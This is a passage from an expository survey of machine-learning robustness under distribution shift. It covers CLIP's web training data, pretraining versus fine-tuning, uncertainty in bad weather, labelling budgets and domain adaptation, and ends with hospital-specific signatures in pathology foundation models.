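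Robustness tests for ImageNet models often use sketches and paintings, because ImageNet is almost entirely photographs. But the web is full of sketches and paintings, so CLIP, which was trained on web images, may already be familiar with them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the images in a standard test set of sketches, compared with only 0.04 percent for ImageNet's training set.

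The team then went beyond near-duplicates and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in the ImageNet training set. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8 percent on the sketches, down from 50.2. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would score about 14 percent, so the closest matches accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

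But this procedure left many other sketches in the training set. After it removed the sketches most like a test sketch of a dog, CLIP could still learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed the whole style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into natural images, renditions (drawings, paintings and similar pictures with simplified textures) and ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers on these labels to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

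The table compares CLIP models trained on equally large sets of 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Adding only renditions, as in the two mixed sets, restored all of the lost accuracy. The many ambiguous images in the random sample, such as collages, were therefore not the main cause of the difference.

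Training on more natural images did not close the gap. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was about 40 percent as accurate as the model trained on a random sample, whether the training sets held 4 million or 57 million images. The team did not test billions of images, where the result might differ.

Broad pretraining therefore helps largely because a broad collection contains the target domain. Renditions made up only an estimated 8 to 14 percent of the random sample, but that was still 4.5 to 8 million pictures. A web collection with millions of pictures of snowy streets should help a car drive in snow, but may do little for a hazard that people rarely photograph.

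Natural images still helped models somewhat in recognising renditions. Models trained on more of them needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy. The researchers describe this as a slight ability to generalise, much weaker than earlier work had assumed.

### What other domains contribute

Kempf's team measured how much a model can learn about one style from other styles. They began with a dataset of mostly photographs and added clip art, infographics, paintings, simple doodles and sketches in different combinations, keeping the total size similar. They tested each model on sketches from a fixed group of classes and had it choose among all the classes in the benchmark.

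| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs, plus sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Photographs and four other styles, with no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs and four other styles, plus sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| Photographs and all five styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Adding the four other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy by 10.6 points, which is 43 percent of the gain from including sketches of the tested classes in the training data. Diversity can therefore help a model with a style missing from its training data, but the effect depends on which styles are added. Some helped a lot, and others slightly reduced accuracy.

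Sketches of other classes did slight harm. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of assigning every sketch to one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. They replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, so the shortcut could no longer cause errors. With the four other styles included, accuracy rose from 28.1 to 36.9 percent.

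A developer could create the same problem by collecting only the easy part of a new domain. If the training set has thousands of cars in snow but no pedestrians in snow, the model may learn that any dark shape in snow is a car, and adding more snow images of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

Doodles were the clearest failure. A model trained on all the styles recognised 50.7 percent of doodles from classes it had seen in doodle form, but only 1.7 percent of those from other classes. The researchers found that the network processed doodles with fewer of the neurons it used for other styles. A separate pathway for doodles would explain why the model could not apply what it had learned about an object from photographs to doodles of it. This evidence is correlational, and the experiments used at most about 10 million images, far fewer than OpenAI's CLIP.

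Retraining a model as large as CLIP without one domain takes a lot of compute, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget several styles instead. Its accuracy on one set of sketches fell from 57.9 to 45.5 percent. On another set, which the team had not used for the forgetting, accuracy fell only from 32.3 to 30.7 percent, so the procedure removed knowledge of particular images more than knowledge of sketches in general.

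### Extrapolation and dataset bias

A pretrained model usually needs fine-tuning on labelled source data, and those data can teach it something misleading. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two reasons why the resulting model might fail:

- **Poor extrapolation.** The new inputs differ from anything in the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on daytime photographs has to work at night.
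- **Dataset bias.** The new inputs look familiar, but a pattern in the fine-tuning data no longer holds. If 90 percent of the cats were indoors and 90 percent of the dogs outdoors, the model may classify a dog on a sofa as a cat.

They argue that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias, and prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs. Suppose the fine-tuning data vary in some directions and not in others. Fine-tuning then arrives at the weights

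$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

Here $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the fine-tuning data. The other term is the part of the initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ that lies in the directions where those data never vary. Pretraining changes the initial weights, so it can affect the final model only in those directions.

A classifier might have two inputs, surface texture and snow cover, and output "road" when their weighted sum is positive and "sidewalk" when it is negative. If all the fine-tuning images show clear weather, snow cover is always 0, so fine-tuning sets the weight on texture to 2 but leaves the weight on snow cover at its initial value. If that value is −3, a snowy road with both inputs at 1 gets a sum of −1 and is misclassified as a sidewalk. If pretraining has already set the weight on snow cover to 0, the sum is 2 and the road is classified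 correctly.

Now suppose the fine-tuning set does include snow, but mostly on sidewalks, because ploughs clear the roads first. Fine-tuning will then give snow cover a negative weight, whatever weight it had after pretraining. On an unploughed road, the pretrained model will make the same mistake as one trained from scratch.

Real networks are far more complicated, but experiments mostly agree with the theorem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned pretrained models on the altered images. The models had substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had a colour tint absent from the training images. They had almost none when a tint matched the class in training but not in testing, or when the class frequencies changed.

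The researchers also divided existing test sets into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and images that could not. In two sets of sketches and other artworks, pretraining helped much more with the second group. In ImageNet-V2, it helped with neither. Among 55 fine-tuned models, including one pretrained on 2 billion captioned images, the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 1.8 points. The researchers suggest that its images are harder examples of familiar kinds, so extrapolation would not help.

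A small set of well-chosen labels can fix a bias that pretraining leaves in place. In CelebA, a large dataset of celebrity photographs, 24 percent of the women but only 2 percent of the men are blond. A hair-colour classifier can therefore do well by relying partly on gender, but it then fails on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA did little to correct this bias.

The team then built a training set of 64 images from 32 photographs of women and a copy of each, edited to change only the hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these images was accurate overall and much more robust for the worst-served group, although the set contained no men. A network trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining enabled CLIP to extrapolate from women to men, and the paired images removed the bias. The method works only if the developer knows which bias to remove.

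The two remedies can also work together. On satellite images from new years and under-represented regions, pretraining corrected mostly different errors from those corrected by retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions. Using both corrected most of the errors that each corrected alone.

Language models are a partial exception to the rule about bias. Cohen-Wang's team discuss a 2020 study in which Tu and colleagues found that pretraining can reduce a language model's reliance on misleading patterns by helping it learn from the few training examples that break them. Pretraining cannot help in this way if the fine-tuning data contain no such examples.

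### How fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model

Fine-tuning can also destroy some of the robustness gained from pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two common ways to adapt a model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, called the head. The results below are averages over ten distribution shifts.

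| Method | Accuracy on the source | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83 | 66 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85 | 59 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | about 86 | about 69 |

A developer who compared the first two methods on source images alone would choose full fine-tuning and lose seven points under shift.

The damage comes from changing the head and the features at the same time. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ is always 0 in the source data. Pretraining has already produced the feature $x_1 + x_2$, so the head only has to multiply it by the right number. Linear probing learns to multiply by 1, which is correct for every input.

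If full fine-tuning starts with the head at 0, gradient descent increases both the head and the feature's weight on $x_1$. With very small steps, it ends with the feature $1.27x_1 + x_2$ and the head at 0.79. The model's overall weight on $x_1$ is then 1, so it fits the source data perfectly. But its overall weight on $x_2$ is only 0.79, so its output is too small whenever $x_2$ matters. Further training on the source data does not correct this.

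Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for networks with two linear layers, and show that stopping the training early does not solve the problem. Training the head first does help, because the head is then nearly right before the features start to change, so they change much less. In the experiments, this order reduced the changes to the features by a factor of 10 to 100. Training the head alone first adds little computation.

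Full fine-tuning is not always worse than linear probing under shift. It did better when the new images were very similar to the source images, and when the pretrained features were poor, as they were with an older pretraining method. Source accuracy does not measure the size of the shift or the quality of the features, so a developer needs other evidence about both.

Feature damage may also explain an apparent conflict between results on ImageNet-V2. Fang's team report considerable robustness for CLIP without any fine-tuning on ImageNet, while Cohen-Wang's team found almost none in pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on it. Fang's team also cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning.

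### Uncertainty estimates in rain and fog

A pretrained model that makes mistakes under shift could still be safe to use if its uncertainty rose where it was wrong. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, tested this with SAM 2, Meta's segmentation model. They attached a new decoder to its image encoder, fine-tuned the model on Cityscapes, and evaluated it on versions of the Cityscapes images with heavy artificial rain or fog. Its score fell from 76.6 mIoU in clear weather to 54.0 in fog and 46.7 in rain.

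The team compared the model's ordinary uncertainty with four methods designed to improve it:

- **Test-time augmentation** flips and rescales the image, then averages the predictions.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** repeats the prediction ten times with random parts of the network switched off.
- **A deep sub-ensemble** has ten decoders that share one encoder, and measures how much they disagree.
- **Evidential learning** trains the network to estimate how much evidence it has for each class.

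They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where lower is better. They also measured the share of wrong pixels that fell in the more uncertain half of each image. Choosing half of the pixels at random would catch 50 percent of the wrong pixels on average.

| Method | Gap in clear weather | Gap in rain | Gap in fog | Wrong pixels caught in rain | Wrong pixels caught in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
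| Ordinary model | 1.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 81% | 80% |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 84% | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 78% | 81% |
| Deep sub-ensemble | 0.7 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 83% | 89% |
| Evidential learning | 5.0 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 75% | 67% |

The ordinary model's uncertainty helped identify its errors, but about a fifth of its wrong pixels were in the half where it was more certain. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy also widened in bad weather, about fivefold in rain. No other method was reliably better. Test-time augmentation had the smallest gap in rain but one of the largest in fog. The deep sub-ensemble had the smallest gap in clear weather, so a developer with only clear images might choose it, but its gap was larger than the ordinary model's in both rain and fog.

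Some of the methods may also be too slow for a moving car. The ordinary model took 59 milliseconds per image, the deep sub-ensemble 315 and Monte Carlo dropout 656.

Landgraf and colleagues used the smallest version of SAM 2, and their artificial rain and fog may differ from real weather. They also fine-tuned the encoder together with a new decoder, which damaged features in Kumar's experiments, so a frozen encoder might have lost less accuracy. However, *GramLoop* (2026) cites other evidence that segmentation with foundation models remains sensitive to the kinds of disturbance found in real images.

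The count of wrong pixels is also limited as a safety measure because it always treats half of each image as uncertain, in clear weather or fog. A high count shows that the model can rank the pixels within an image by risk, but not that it can recognise when a whole scene is unfamiliar. A car would need to recognise unfamiliar scenes to know when to slow down or hand control to a person.

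## Experiments that compare spending on labels with spending on unlabelled data

Most experiments on adaptation and pretraining report a method's gains but not its cost. A few studies give each strategy the same budget, or the same small number of target labels, and compare the resulting models.

### A fixed budget for chemical patents

Bai, Ritter and Xu (2021), in *Pre-train or Annotate?*, treated the choice as a shopping problem. A developer with a budget $B$ can buy $X_a$ labelled sentences at $C_a$ each and $X_p$ hours of pretraining at $C_p$ an hour. The aim is to maximise

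$$U(X_a, X_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_a C_a + X_p C_p \le B$$

where $U$ is the score of the finished model on the target task.

In one test, a language model had to find and classify terms, such as the names of chemicals, in patents that describe how to make compounds. Students labelled the text for $13 an hour, or about 60 cents a sentence. Pretraining a model called ProcBERT on scientific papers, patents and recipes took 74 hours on rented chips and cost $620. The alternative was to download BERT, an older general-purpose language model, for free and spend the whole budget on labels. Both strategies could also use existing labelled text from biomedical papers. The F1 score below runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed terms and false alarms.

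| Budget | Sentences, labels only | F1, labels only | Sentences, with pretraining | F1, with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 1,166 | 93.3 | 133 | 91.1 |
| $1,500 | 2,500 | 94.1 | 1,466 | 94.7 |
| $2,300 | 3,833 | 94.8 | 2,800 | 95.2 |

With a budget of $700, pretraining left only $80 for labels, and the model did worse than it did when the whole budget went to labels. Pretraining did better with a budget of $1,500, which left enough money for labels. The two strategies tied at about $1,085.

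For laboratory protocols, the two approaches tied at a budget of about $775 when the developer already had labelled patents to learn from, and at about $1,395 without any labelled source data. Existing source labels reduced the need for new ones, so pretraining became worthwhile at a lower budget.

When the two models' overall scores tied at $1,395, the pretrained model did better on terms that neither model had seen in its labelled data, scoring 57.2 compared with 55.8 for the model trained with more labels. It did worse on terms that both had seen, scoring 84.8 compared with 85.4. A developer who worries mainly about unfamiliar inputs might therefore prefer pretraining even when the overall scores are the same.

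These are 2021 prices for small models, and the calculation treats the engineers' time as a fixed cost. It also assumes that the developer knows how much data the target score requires. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption and presents a method for planning several rounds of collection, with a price for each kind of data and a penalty for failing to reach the target score by the deadline.

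### When the pretrained model is free

Downloading a finished model avoids the $620 cost of pretraining. If ProcBERT is free, $880 would pay for labelling the 1,466 sentences that gave a score of 94.7, compared with the $2,300 of labels it took to reach 94.8 without ProcBERT. The remaining choice is then between spending on labels and spending on further training with unlabelled data.

Kang, Xu and Ritter (2023), in *Distill or Annotate?*, studied a developer who needs a small model that is cheap to run. The developer can buy more human labels for it or use distillation, which works as follows:

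1. Fine-tune a large free model on the human labels already bought.
2. Run it on unlabelled text and record the probabilities it gives to each possible answer.
3. Train the small model to reproduce those probabilities.

The large model had 11 billion parameters and the small one 60 million. On a fact-checking task with 5,000 labels already collected, spending another $150 on labels brought the small model to 68.9 percent accuracy, while spending $150 on computing for distillation brought it to 74.8 percent. Matching a $101 distillation run took about $1,030 of extra labels. Labels did give better results with far more money, as the small model reached 76.9 percent using every available label, at an extra cost of $12,899.

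Distillation did better in almost all the comparisons on six language tasks. The exceptions were cases where the extra budget was so small that fine-tuning the large model used up most of it.

The unlabelled text itself contributed very little. When the small model learned from its own predictions on 100,000 unlabelled examples, its score fell on five of the six tasks and rose by 0.4 points on the other. The benefit came from what the large model had learned in pretraining, which the unlabelled text helped transfer to the small model.

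Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern in images. They fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 on six datasets, using two amounts of labelled data for each, which ranged from 1 to 80 labels per class across the datasets. Fine-tuning a small part of the network on the labels alone often matched methods that also trained on thousands of unlabelled images. The unlabelled images still helped when the researchers averaged pseudo-labels from several different fine-tuned models. Neither study tested a move to a new domain, where unlabelled target data are more useful.

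### When a model drafts the labels

In the patent experiment, on a total budget of $1,085, ProcBERT with about 775 labelled sentences matched BERT with about 1,810, so $620 of pretraining replaced roughly 1,030 labels. If having a model draft the labels halved the price of labelling, those 1,030 labels would cost about $310, making labelling cheaper than pretraining.

A model can also replace the annotators. Kang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label laboratory protocols at 4.6 cents per example, compared with 26 cents for human annotators. Spending $200 on these labels still produced a worse small model than spending $200 on distillation.

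The price gap was much larger in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which compared two sources of preference data for training chatbots. Preference data consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. The team estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30. A pair that one language model wrote and another judged cost about one cent for general questions and two cents for summaries. They trained three open models on each kind of data and had another language model compare the models' answers with reference answers.

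The model-made data gave most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or declined. Human data for general questions barely helped at budgets up to $1,000, but at $13,000 they beat the best result from model-made data for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched model-made data.

For summaries, splitting the budget between human and model-made data worked less well than using either source alone. Llama-3.1-8B won 72 percent of its comparisons after training on model-made data and 59 percent after training on $13,000 of human data. When the team spent 95 to 99 percent of the $13,000 on human data and the rest on model-made data, it won only 52 to 56 percent. The judge's choices matched those of two human judges on 66 to 78 percent of a small sample, roughly as often as the two humans agreed with each other.

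People can instead check the labels that a model is most likely to have got wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested this with a model that criticises its own labels. If 80 percent of the labels are right and the criticism is perfect, people need to check only the other 20 percent. In the paper's experiments, the criticism missed some errors, which slightly lowered the accuracy of models trained on the labels. Adding a 10 percent buffer to the checking budget nearly removed this drop in accuracy on four of six datasets.

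*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, and models labelled tens of millions more. The human-verified pairs made up a couple of percent of the final data but accounted for most of the improvement.

All of these tasks involve text or images that current models already handle fairly well, so results on them are weak evidence about what would happen under a shift such as deep snow.

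### Adaptation with a free foundation model

*What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) measures how much unsupervised domain adaptation adds to a strong pretrained model on street scenes. They fine-tuned DINOv2 on labelled source images, with and without adaptation to unlabelled Cityscapes images. The source images were either synthetic, with labels that the graphics software produces automatically, or real, from other driving datasets. Training on all the Cityscapes labels gives about 85 mIoU.

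| Labelled source data | Source-only fine-tuning | With adaptation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Synthetic: GTA5, SYNTHIA and SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
| Synthetic: GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| Real: BDD100K | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Real: BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

With GTA5 alone, adaptation closed most of the gap to full labelling. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from the same source in *Rein++*, raising the Cityscapes score from 71.9 to 78.2. But the gain fell from 8.0 points to 1.8 when Englert's team generated pseudo-labels only once instead of updating them during training.

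Adaptation helped less when the source data was more varied. After UrbanSyn and SYNTHIA were added, source-only fine-tuning nearly matched adaptation from GTA5 alone. With three real source datasets, the score was 0.3 points lower with adaptation than without it, though this may be chance because the study gives only one score per setting. Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, had already found only a marginal gain from adapting between two real datasets with a large DINOv2 model.

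Adaptation also protected against a poor choice of source data. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the score of source-only fine-tuning by 3.8 points, but lowered the adapted model's score by only 0.7. When the developers added four more driving datasets to the unlabelled set, the adapted model scored 82.2, 6.3 points above source-only fine-tuning on the same poor mixture. A developer without target labels cannot directly tell which mixture is poor, so adaptation can be a useful safeguard even if its usual gain is small.

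To check whether the models had become too specialised, the team also tested them on WildDash2, a varied set of road scenes not used in training. Adaptation to Cityscapes raised the WildDash2 score by 0.8 to 3.5 points for all five source mixtures in the table.

Collecting more unlabelled target images barely helped. With GTA5 as the starting point, extra Cityscapes images lowered the score from 79.8 to 79.5, and images from the four other datasets raised it to 80.3. With the best synthetic mixture as the starting point, the score was 81.5 with Cityscapes alone, 81.5 with the extra images and 81.3 with the other datasets.

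*Combining MixMatch and Active Learning for Better Accuracy with Fewer Labels* (2019) gives a rule for choosing between buying a label and buying more unlabelled images. The developer estimates how many unlabelled images one label can replace at the same accuracy, and buys the label if that number exceeds the label's price divided by the image's. If a label costs $30 and an unlabelled image costs 10 cents, the label has to replace more than 300 images. Once more unlabelled images stop improving accuracy, no number of them can replace a label, so the rule favours labels at any price.

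Cityscapes is a fairly easy target because its scenes were filmed on clear days. The three real source datasets are far more varied and include the Swiss images of fog, rain, snow and night. Englert and colleagues argue that a carmaker would usually have such varied labelled data. A developer who has only clear-weather labels and wants a car to drive in snow faces the opposite problem.

### Adding 186 labelled images

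Englert and colleagues then gave both strategies true labels for 186 of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The adapted models could still use the remaining images without labels.

| Source data | Source-only, then 186 labels | Adaptation, then 186 labels | All 2,975 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic datasets | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Three real datasets | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

Labelling 186 images at the Cityscapes rate of at least 1.5 hours each would take about 279 hours and cost $5,580 at $20 an hour. Labelling all 2,975 would take about 4,460 hours and cost about $89,000. Adaptation with 186 labelled images therefore matched the full set at a sixteenth of the labelling cost.

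Labelled and unlabelled data complemented each other. Over a baseline trained on the three synthetic datasets, adaptation alone added 1.8 points, the 186 labels alone added 3.3, and the two together added 5.4.

With the three real datasets, the 186 labels were less useful on their own. They raised the source-only model's Cityscapes score only from 83.0 to 83.5, and its WildDash2 score fell from 73.9 to 71.7. The adapted model's WildDash2 score fell less, from 74.7 to 73.8. Fine-tuning on a small, narrow set of target labels can therefore make a model worse on other domains, and testing only on the target domain would not reveal this.

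### Choosing which images to label

*Active domain adaptation* tries to get more from a small labelling budget by choosing which target images to label. *Unified modality separation* (2025) lists several ways to choose. Some methods select images on which the model is uncertain or several classifiers disagree, and others select images that differ most from the source.

Many of these methods repeat a cycle of labelling a few images, retraining and choosing again. Yan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TC-ADA*, make the whole selection at once:

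1. Adapt a model to the target domain using source labels and unlabelled target images.
2. Use DINOv3 to describe every target image, both as a whole and in eight separate regions.
3. Pick images one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest score.
4. Have people label the chosen images.
5. Train on the labelled source images, the labelled target images and the remaining unlabelled ones.

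The score in the third step is

$$A = D \times w_{\text{density}} \times w_{\text{rare}}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the image to the most similar one already chosen. The density weight is lower for isolated images that resemble few others. The last weight is higher for images in which the adapted model confidently finds rare classes, such as bicycles. An image with a distance of 0.3 and weights of 0.8 and 1.5 scores 0.36. It beats an isolated image with a distance of 0.5 and weights of 0.4 and 1, which scores 0.20.

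Yan's team tested the method on transfer from Cityscapes to the Swiss bad-weather images, using a DINOv3 network throughout. The labelling hours below assume Sakaridis's figure of 3.3 hours per image.

| Swiss images added to the labelled clear-weather images | Labelling hours | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.3 |
| 1,600 unlabelled | 0 | 72.9 |
| 25 labelled at random, the rest unlabelled | 83 | 76.9 |
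| 25 labelled by selection, the rest unlabelled | 83 | 77.7 |
| 1,600 labelled | 5,280 | 78.3 |

Using the 25 selected images came within 0.6 points of using the full set. Using all 1,600 Swiss labels without the clear-weather images also gave 77.7. The method used 23 to 140 labelled images on four other shifts and came within 1.9 points of training on all the target labels.

Most of this gain came from having some target labels and a training method that used them well. Careful selection added only 0.8 points over random choice, and 0.5 points when adapting from synthetic images to Cityscapes. But extra labels raise an already high score slowly, so even a small advantage can save many labels. In single runs, 100 random Swiss images gave 77.6, about the same as the 25 selected ones, so selection saved 75 labels, or about 250 hours of labelling. Choosing the images in two rounds instead of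 one helped slightly in five of six tests.

The clear-weather labels also remained important. A smaller network trained on 25 labelled Swiss images and the remaining Swiss images without labels scored 57.1. Adding the Cityscapes labels raised the score to 69.1.

The method relied on more than 83 hours of labelling, because Yan and colleagues chose parts of their design by comparing scores on the 406 labelled Swiss validation images, which also served as the test set. At 3.3 hours each, those labels represent about 1,340 hours of work. A developer who reuses the finished design may avoid much of that tuning but cannot be sure that it will suit a new domain.

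The selection rule also has a safety weakness. It gives less weight to isolated images, and it gives a bonus to a rare class only if the model already recognises it. An unusual hazard that the model mistakes for road would therefore get no bonus and might never reach an annotator.

Mixing labelled and unlabelled data worked for street scenes but not for Banerjee's chatbots, possibly because the two sources provide different information only for street scenes. Unlabelled street images show what the target domain looks like, and a few labels identify the classes of its unfamiliar surfaces. Banerjee's two sources both supply preference labels, so one can mostly replace the other.

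### Metadata as another source of information

Results outside driving are less consistent. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptation with ordinary supervised fine-tuning in four scientific fields, starting from DINOv3. Adaptation improved results substantially on satellite images but worsened them on camera-trap photographs. It made little difference on chest X-rays and, with all but one method, on microscope images.

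The team's own method, FINO, uses metadata, the records of where, when and how a device captured each image. Scientific datasets often include these at almost no extra cost. FINO continues self-supervised training on the images and adds a task based on the metadata. Training rewards features that predict informative metadata, such as the region a satellite image shows, and penalises features that reveal misleading metadata, such as the year. The developer then freezes the network and trains a small classifier on labelled examples.

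FINO beat both supervised fine-tuning and adaptation in all four fields, without using unlabelled test images. The developer still has to decide which facts to encourage and which to suppress, and the team used held-out validation data when prior knowledge was not enough to decide. Some facts should be neither encouraged nor suppressed. In the microscope images, accuracy fell whether training encouraged or suppressed information about the cell line, because the cell line was entangled with the antibody that made particular structures visible.

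## Evidence from hospitals and self-driving vehicles

Most of the experiments so far use public benchmarks, where researchers pick the source and target domains in advance. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a robotaxi company enters a new city, the data shifts in ways nobody designed. Evidence from such settings is more useful to developers but harder to interpret, because many things change at once.

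### Fewer labels at a new hospital

In medicine, the usual field test is to run a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, did this for six tasks at once. Their method, REMEDIS, is an early attempt to replace a new hospital's labels with pretraining:

1. Start with a network that has learned to classify hundreds of millions of labelled everyday photographs.
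2. Continue with contrastive pretraining on unlabelled medical images of the right type, such as 2.3 million photographs of the retina.
3. Fine-tune on labelled images from the original site.
4. Test at the new site, first with none of its labels, then after further fine-tuning on some or all of them.

The baseline skipped the second step. Most of the scores below are AUCs (areas under the curve). An AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For skin conditions, the score is the share of cases in which the right answer was among the model's top three.

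| Task at the new site | Baseline, no new labels | REMEDIS, no new labels | Baseline, all new labels | REMEDIS, all new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.844 | 0.864 |
| Swelling of the retina | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.816 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.835 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.958 |
| Survival with colorectal cancer | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.798 |
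| Breast cancer within 39 months | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.750 |

In every row, pretraining on unlabelled medical images raised performance above the baseline, but labels from the new site raised it more. The two also worked well together. REMEDIS matched the fully labelled baseline with 1 to 33 percent of the new site's labels, depending on the task.

Azizi and colleagues estimate that this saves 193 to 2,878 hours of clinicians' time per task, or $32,000 to $394,000. The larger saving may be in time spent waiting for labels. The label in the survival task is whether the patient died of the cancer within five years, and collecting 645 examples took more than five years.

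Neither pretraining nor labels from the new hospital fully restored performance on mammograms. REMEDIS scored 0.870 at the British sites that supplied its labelled data and 0.725 at an American hospital. Training on all of the American hospital's labels raised the score only to 0.750. Some of the gap may come from a different mix of patients, and more training data would not remove that part.

All of these tests used old records, so no patient's care depended on the results. The survival task tested later patients at the same institution rather than patients at a new hospital. The first step used a huge set of labelled photographs, so the savings are not due to unlabelled data alone.

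### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and scans. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans a little differently, leaving a signature unrelated to the disease. Several research groups have pretrained foundation models on millions of such slides. Even with that much data, self-supervised training rewards a model for capturing any recurring pattern, including the signature.

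De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 small image patches, taken from five types of tissue and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours of the same tissue type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

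Both counts are totals over all the patches. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours of its own tissue type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75, and the model groups images more by centre than by tissue. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score the paper singles out is 0.74, for Phikon-v2.

The researchers then traced the mistakes of a simple classifier that gave each patch the most common tissue type among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. With five centres, about 20 percent should have come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre, because the model was matching patches by laboratory instead of by tissue.

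A later, larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), introduced PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It found weaknesses in all 20 models tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, the hospital of origin could be predicted from the models' features with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

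A model can recognise the hospital without relying on it, so these accuracies don't measure the danger directly. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compare the two signals for each image:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{diagnosis}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{diagnosis}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{diagnosis}}$ is the average distance, in the model's features, to the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest images with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. If these are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the diagnosis matters more. If we swap them, the margin is −0.2 and the hospital matters more.

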